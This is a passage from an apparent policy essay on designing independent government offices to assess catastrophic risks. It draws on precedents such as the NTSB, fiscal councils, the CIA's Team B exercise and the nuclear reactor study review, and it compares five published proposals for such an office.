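US aviation separates investigation from rule-making more fully than the Red Book recommended. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot make rules. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because its investigators might have to criticise the department's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After a fire in an airliner's hold in 1988, the board urged the FAA to require fire detectors and extinguishers in holds of that type. The FAA refused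 because of the cost. In May 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down a ValuJet aircraft in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and the FAA then required the equipment.

The board did not have to weigh airlines' costs and saw the danger clearly, but it could not make anyone act. Requiring a reply to recommendations helps a little. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a similar board for American nuclear weapons sites, where the Department of Energy must let the board in and answer its recommendations, though it can reject them. Brookhaven National Laboratory studied the idea of a safety board for nuclear power, interviewing more than 40 people from the nuclear and aviation industries, but Congress never created one. Crash investigators also have wreckage to examine, while a catastrophic-risk centre would have to rely on near misses, such as laboratory leaks.

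Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, founded in 2003, sets the national threat level for international terrorism. Ministers do not choose the level, and the analysts come from many departments and agencies. The centre's independence is incomplete, because it is part of MI5, the security service that investigates plots. Between 2006, when the government began publishing the level, and 2022, the centre lowered it from "severe" to "substantial" five times. It did so despite having also lowered the level in May 2005, a few weeks before bombers killed 52 people in London. A parliamentary committee later found the 2005 decision reasonable on the intelligence available.

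In those sixteen years, however, the British level never fell below "substantial", the middle of five levels. American officials never used the two lowest colours on their scale either. The terrorist threat may have justified this in both countries. If it did not, moving the decision away from ministers was not enough to remove the fear of failing to warn.

### Protecting money and tenure

Separate staff can still lose their jobs for an unwelcome estimate, as several American intelligence officials apparently did in 2025. The best evidence on protecting them comes from independent fiscal councils, which produce or check a government's economic and budget forecasts. Finance ministers like optimistic forecasts because higher predicted growth implies more tax revenue, which lets them promise more spending without admitting to a deficit. Frankel and Schreger, in *Over-optimistic official forecasts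 and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that governments whose deficits exceeded the European limit of 3% of national income routinely predicted a rapid improvement that did not come. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution provided forecasts.

In European Union data going back to 1999, governments with a fiscal council overestimated the next year's budget balance by less than governments without one. The difference was about 0.7% of national income. For economic growth forecasts, it was only a little over 0.1 percentage points. The countries that created councils may already have been more careful. After allowing for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected them all, the estimates still point towards less optimism, but most are too imprecise to rule out chance. The effect on accuracy, which counts errors in both directions, looks larger.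 A council reduced the average error in budget forecasts by about 1% of national income, or roughly two-thirds, though this estimate is also imprecise.

Newer and stronger evidence comes from *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), which uses differences in when, or whether, 55 countries in Europe and Latin America introduced councils between 1998 and 2019. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years of a council's introduction. Errors in revenue and spending forecasts fell after four to five years, which would make sense if governments gradually learned that somebody would catch their errors.

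This is encouraging for a risk centre, with two large reservations. Fiscal councils find out every year whether their forecasts were right, and some of the improvement still took about five years to appear. A centre that assessed the risk of extinction would never get that feedback. Councils also restrain governments that want good news, so their success suggests that an independent office can resist pressure to reassure, but it is not evidence that such an office would resist its own temptation to alarm people.

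No one has shown that protected budgets make fiscal councils work. Researchers who looked separately at councils with legal independence or budget safeguards could not tell which features mattered. The recommended protections therefore rest partly on common sense. *Nezavisne fiskalne institucije* (2026), a European Commission presentation on these councils, advises governments to put a council's status in law and to protect its appointments, hiring, resources and access to information.

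Access to information may be the least obvious of these safeguards. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that international agencies' deficit forecasts for 15 European countries shared some of the bias in governments' forecasts. The agencies' staff relied on governments for information and seem to have absorbed the political bias with it. A British risk centre could have made the same mistake by asking the health department whether it had a national plan for SARS. To check the answer, its staff would have needed the right to see the plan.

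Legal protection for an assessment office lasts only as long as the legislature wants it to. Hungary set up a fiscal council in 2009, and after the council criticised a new government's plans in 2010, parliament cut off the money for its staff. In Britain, by contrast, the chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility without the consent of a parliamentary committee. American presidents have more freedom to dismiss officials. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful executive agency from dismissal at will, and in May 2025 President Trump removed the vice-chair of the National Transportation Safety Board before his term ended. An office that belongs to Congress is safer from the president, but Congress can close it, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

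Protecting experts' independence also shelters those who are lazy or have a cause to promote. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, therefore asks for outside evaluations of fiscal councils, on the principle that independence requires accountability. A catastrophic-risk centre would need such evaluations more, because events would rarely expose its mistakes.

### Setting up a rival assessment

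Staff with secure jobs may still search only for evidence that supports their fears if they all share the same ones. One possible remedy, drawn from models of competing advisers, is to pay someone to look for evidence against those fears. The American government tried something like this in 1976.

After critics accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union, the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let three teams of outsiders write rival assessments from the same secret evidence the CIA used. The teams covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims. "Team B" usually refers to the team on strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. The organisers chose its members because they already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did.

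Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of a new bomber, the Backfire, by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that one might therefore already be in service. American analysts reasoned in much the same way about Iraq in 2002.

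In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agency had also overestimated the pace of Soviet nuclear modernisation throughout the period from 1974 to 1986. Team B had therefore pushed estimates that were already too high even higher. Pipes maintained that his team had understood Soviet doctrine. Warsaw Pact plans that emerged after the cold war did include heavy use of nuclear weapons in Europe, but such plans do not show that Soviet leaders expected to win. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that choosing Team B from one side of the debate had reduced the value of the exercise. It had a higher opinion of the teams that worked on technical questions.

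A review of nuclear power went better. In 1975 a government study, WASH-1400, calculated that reactors were far less dangerous than many everyday hazards. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their group of seven included Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had criticised the study, and a scientist from the electricity industry's research institute. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

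The Lewis group's members held opposing views and had a published calculation to check, while Team B's members agreed with each other and had to judge what foreign leaders secretly believed. The models would predict the difference in their results, though two cases cannot prove much.

Governments also use red teams, groups whose job is to attack a conclusion before anyone acts on it. In 2011 some CIA officers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, as high as 95%. A red team put it between 40% and 60%. Bin Laden was there, so the officers' estimate was closer, but one case is not enough to tell who judged such evidence better. The red team showed President Obama how much the figure depended on who was judging, and he treated the odds as roughly even when he ordered the raid.

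Even with permanent rivals, a government can disregard a correct assessment if most agencies disagree with it, as the Iraq case showed. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts thought that Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. They were right, but most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, and a government that wanted a war could cite the majority.

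A sponsor can also order a rival assessment simply because it dislikes the first one. To prevent this, the law could require rival assessments on a fixed schedule and have someone other than the sponsor choose the members. The main difficulty is finding enough experts. For some engineered pathogens, there may be so few that both teams would have to consult the same ones.

### Publishing methods and probabilities

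Publication lets outsiders find mistakes that the assessors do not want to find, as Kent did with the collider report. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the Red Book's principles, and in its 1984 guidance it stressed openness about an assessment's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

Another argument for openness, made by Boyd and Wilson (2021) in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, is that once a government has announced a risk, it must either deal with it or admit that it accepts it. New Zealand kept its register of about 42 national risks secret. After a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, a journalist's request led to the release of part of the entry on terrorism, which rated the threat "very high". Boyd and Wilson could not find out how the register had rated the threat before the attack.

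Britain's experience with pandemic influenza suggests that announcing a risk commits a government to less than advocates of publication hope. But publication let the Covid-19 inquiry and the public see what officials had claimed.

Published forecasts can be hard to score because they may change what happens. Suppose an office warns of a hundred separate outbreaks, each with a 20% chance of spreading, and the government's response cuts each chance to 5%. About five will spread, and the office will seem to have exaggerated the risk fourfold, even though 20% was the correct chance without the response. The office can partly avoid this problem by stating two probabilities, one if the government does nothing and one if it takes a named precaution.

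Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) found in *Forecasting with Feedback* that a biased forecast can have the smallest expected squared error if the forecaster does not know how the government will react. Suppose an epidemic will kill 30,000 people if nobody acts, and the government is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to take measures that save as many lives as the number of deaths forecast. A forecast of 20,000 leads to either 30,000 or 10,000 deaths, so it is right on average but always wrong by 10,000. A forecast of 18,000 leads to either 30,000 or 12,000 deaths, for errors of 12,000 and 6,000. Its average squared error is 10% lower, even though it is too low on average and leads to 1,000 more expected deaths.

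A sponsor who rewarded the office strictly by its score would therefore encourage it to understate dangers that the government might act on. It is safer to use scores to check the office's work than to set its pay.

In an objection to openness, Parson wrote that bioterrorism needs an assessment process that is "both trusted and secret", and he saw no obvious way to design one. A detailed public study might help an attacker choose a germ. But measures against bioterrorism would also restrict research and civil liberties, so the public would have to trust officials to weigh those losses in private.

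A centre can publish much of an assessment even when the evidence is secret. The study of Canadian intelligence analysts reported how well they judged probabilities but did not reveal their sources. A centre could likewise give its secret forecasts to an auditor, who would publish their accuracy scores each year and the forecasts themselves after a decade or two. Outsiders with security clearance could examine the rest, much as Fineberg's committee examined WHO's internal documents.

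Someone needs to argue for liberty when it conflicts with security. The secret American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents offers a precedent. Since 2015 it has been able to call on outside lawyers with security clearance to argue for privacy, and a biosecurity panel could include civil-liberties lawyers and working biologists on the same terms. These measures answer perhaps half of Parson's objection. An auditor can score forecasts of small attacks and seized materials, but not an estimate of the chance that an attack will kill 100 million people. The public would have to trust the people who had seen the evidence for that estimate.

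### Withdrawing risks and closing the office

Lists of dangers tend to grow because officials are reluctant to withdraw warnings, which is also why American officials rarely lowered the colour-coded terrorism alert. Astronomers avoid this problem because new measurements of an orbit show whether an object threatens Earth. For other hazards, a centre could give every entry an expiry date, like those on the alerts that replaced the colour scale, so that staff would have to justify keeping it on the list.

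A quota that withdrew one risk for each one added would be simpler, but it would ignore what the entries are worth. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, notes that critics called a similar rule irrational when President Trump, in his first term, told agencies to repeal two regulations for every new one. A fixed probability cutoff could bias the estimates. European governments that had to keep their deficits under 3% of GDP made unrealistic forecasts that they would, and staff who would lose their work if a risk's probability fell below 1 in 10,000 might find reasons to keep their estimate above that.

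Reviews can also discard real dangers. Suppose a list includes five serious hazards, and each review has a 2% chance of wrongly dropping any given one for good. Over ten years, yearly reviews would lose about one of the five on average, while reviews every five years would lose about 0.2. A centre could reduce the harm by publishing what evidence would lead it to restore each risk it withdrew. For example, if an office had dropped comets, as Posner did, the discovery of many dark comets should put them back on the list.

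A legislature can also set a closing date for the whole office. Under a 1977 Texas law, most state agencies close after about twelve years unless the legislature renews them. Legislators have abolished dozens of agencies this way, many of them small, but they renew most. A closing date gives staff a reason to discover something alarming in the final year. It also lets a sponsor get rid of an unwelcome office by doing nothing, or lose a useful one by accident. Parts of the main American law on pandemic preparedness lapsed in September 2023, only a few years after Covid-19 appeared, because Congress had not renewed them.

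### Five proposals

Livermore, a law professor, proposes that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) lead a government-wide review of catastrophic risks. OIRA already checks whether the benefits of new regulations justify their costs. But agencies choose what to regulate, so nobody applies the same test to a decision not to act. Livermore thinks inaction is the main danger with catastrophic risks. He rejects Niskanen's view that agencies naturally do too much, for much the same reasons as Dunleavy does.

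OIRA has prompted agencies to act before. Under George W. Bush it sent a dozen public letters suggesting new measures, including a letter urging the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats. Under Livermore's proposal, OIRA would invite public comments, work through the backlog of neglected risks and then update its review regularly. An office used to asking whether a measure is worth its cost seems unlikely to exaggerate threats. But OIRA is already overstretched, so Livermore wants Congress to give it more money for the review.

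Phillips-Robins (2022) instead proposes, in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, that each relevant agency send OIRA a yearly plan. The plan would give experts' estimates of each risk's probability and severity, describe the uncertainties, and propose ways to reduce the risk. Agencies could not ignore a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. This would reveal neglected risks, but the agency estimating a risk would often be the one asking to deal with it, as in Britain.

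Both proposals rely on an executive order, which the next president can revoke. Phillips-Robins also wanted to add catastrophic risks to the government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. President Biden's budget office revised that guidance in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version.

Boyd and Wilson prefer a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks in New Zealand, with guaranteed funding and reporting duties set in law. They considered several other places for the role, including the prime minister's department, where politicians could use it for their own ends, and the auditor-general's office, where it might get too little attention. They admit that governments sometimes ignore the country's similar commissioner for the environment. Their commissioner would also oversee measures to reduce the risks, and they want to reward people for identifying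 risks instead of playing them down. Such rewards would correct for neglect, but they would also formalise the incentive McCluskey describes.

*Future Proof*, a 2021 plan by Toby Ord and two colleagues, proposed that Britain appoint a government chief risk officer. A House of Lords committee made a similar recommendation that December. Departments would remain responsible for their own risks, but a senior official at the centre of government would challenge their assessments. The government instead created the post of head of resilience in the Cabinet Office. A chief risk officer would in any case have worked for the ministers whose preparations were being judged.

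Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a design for an imagined American government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One team would only estimate the risk of catastrophe. At each major stage, such as before staff began using a new model, it would give probabilities for what could go wrong if the project continued, and others would decide whether to continue. She goes further than the Red Book because competition with other countries could distort the judgement of anyone managing the project. She also suggests weekly meetings to keep the separate teams talking.

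She would also keep the analysts who track foreign AI projects separate from the people building the American one. The builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster, while playing down the threat from their own project. However, the risk team would work inside the project it was assessing, and much of its work would presumably be secret.

| Proposal | Who assesses | Who acts | Main protection | Main check |
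|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | OIRA, with other agencies | Agencies and Congress | Executive order | Public comment |
| Phillips-Robins | Each agency | Often the same agency | Executive order | Public reports |
| Boyd and Wilson | Parliamentary commissioner | Government, with the commissioner overseeing | Law and guaranteed funding | Publication and peer review |
| House of Lords committee | Departments and a chief risk officer | Departments | Senior post | Challenge from the centre |
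| Hastings-Woodhouse | Separate risk team | Project leaders and a board | Separate staff | Internal audit team |

None of these proposals sets a date for the centre to close or requires a formal rival assessment of the danger itself, although Boyd and Wilson do want independent experts to look for weaknesses in existing plans. Most of the designers worried that governments would neglect catastrophic risks, so they gave less thought to how a centre might overstate them.

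### Applying the designs to Posner's centre

On this evidence, Posner's centre should assess risks and leave the response to others. It would probably be safest as an office of Congress, with funding set several years ahead, a director on a long fixed term, and a legal right to see agencies' data and plans. Agencies would have to respond publicly to its findings. This design would keep the centre away from countermeasure budgets and prevent a president from dismissing its staff. It would also put the centre further from the people who act in an emergency, and they might not listen to it.

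Rival assessments conflict with the idea of a single centre, and duplicating everything would be wasteful. If the centre covered twenty hazards, an outside panel could reassess two each year, chosen at random. The team responsible for each hazard would face a one in ten chance of a check every year, and nobody could order a second opinion just because the first was unwelcome. Publishing both estimates would let politicians quote whichever they preferred, so the panel and the centre's team should also publish a joint statement of exactly where they disagreed.

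Secure tenure conflicts with a closing date. Putting expiry dates on the hazards instead of the office would avoid most of the conflict. Outside evaluators could review the centre every ten years or so and recommend closing it, but Congress would have to vote for closure. They should judge the centre by how well it had searched and reasoned, not by how much danger it had found. Boyd and Wilson's reward for finding risks could follow the same principle if a thorough search earned equal credit whether or not it found a threat.

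The arrangement would suit asteroids almost perfectly, though astronomers already do most of this work without a centre. It would suit particle accelerators fairly well, because the calculations can be public and many physicists have no stake in any given machine. It would be harder to use for engineered pandemics, because the rival panel would need security clearances from the government it was supposed to be independent of. Many of the qualified biologists would also depend on grants for the research being assessed, and most of the others would have entered the field because they feared such pandemics.
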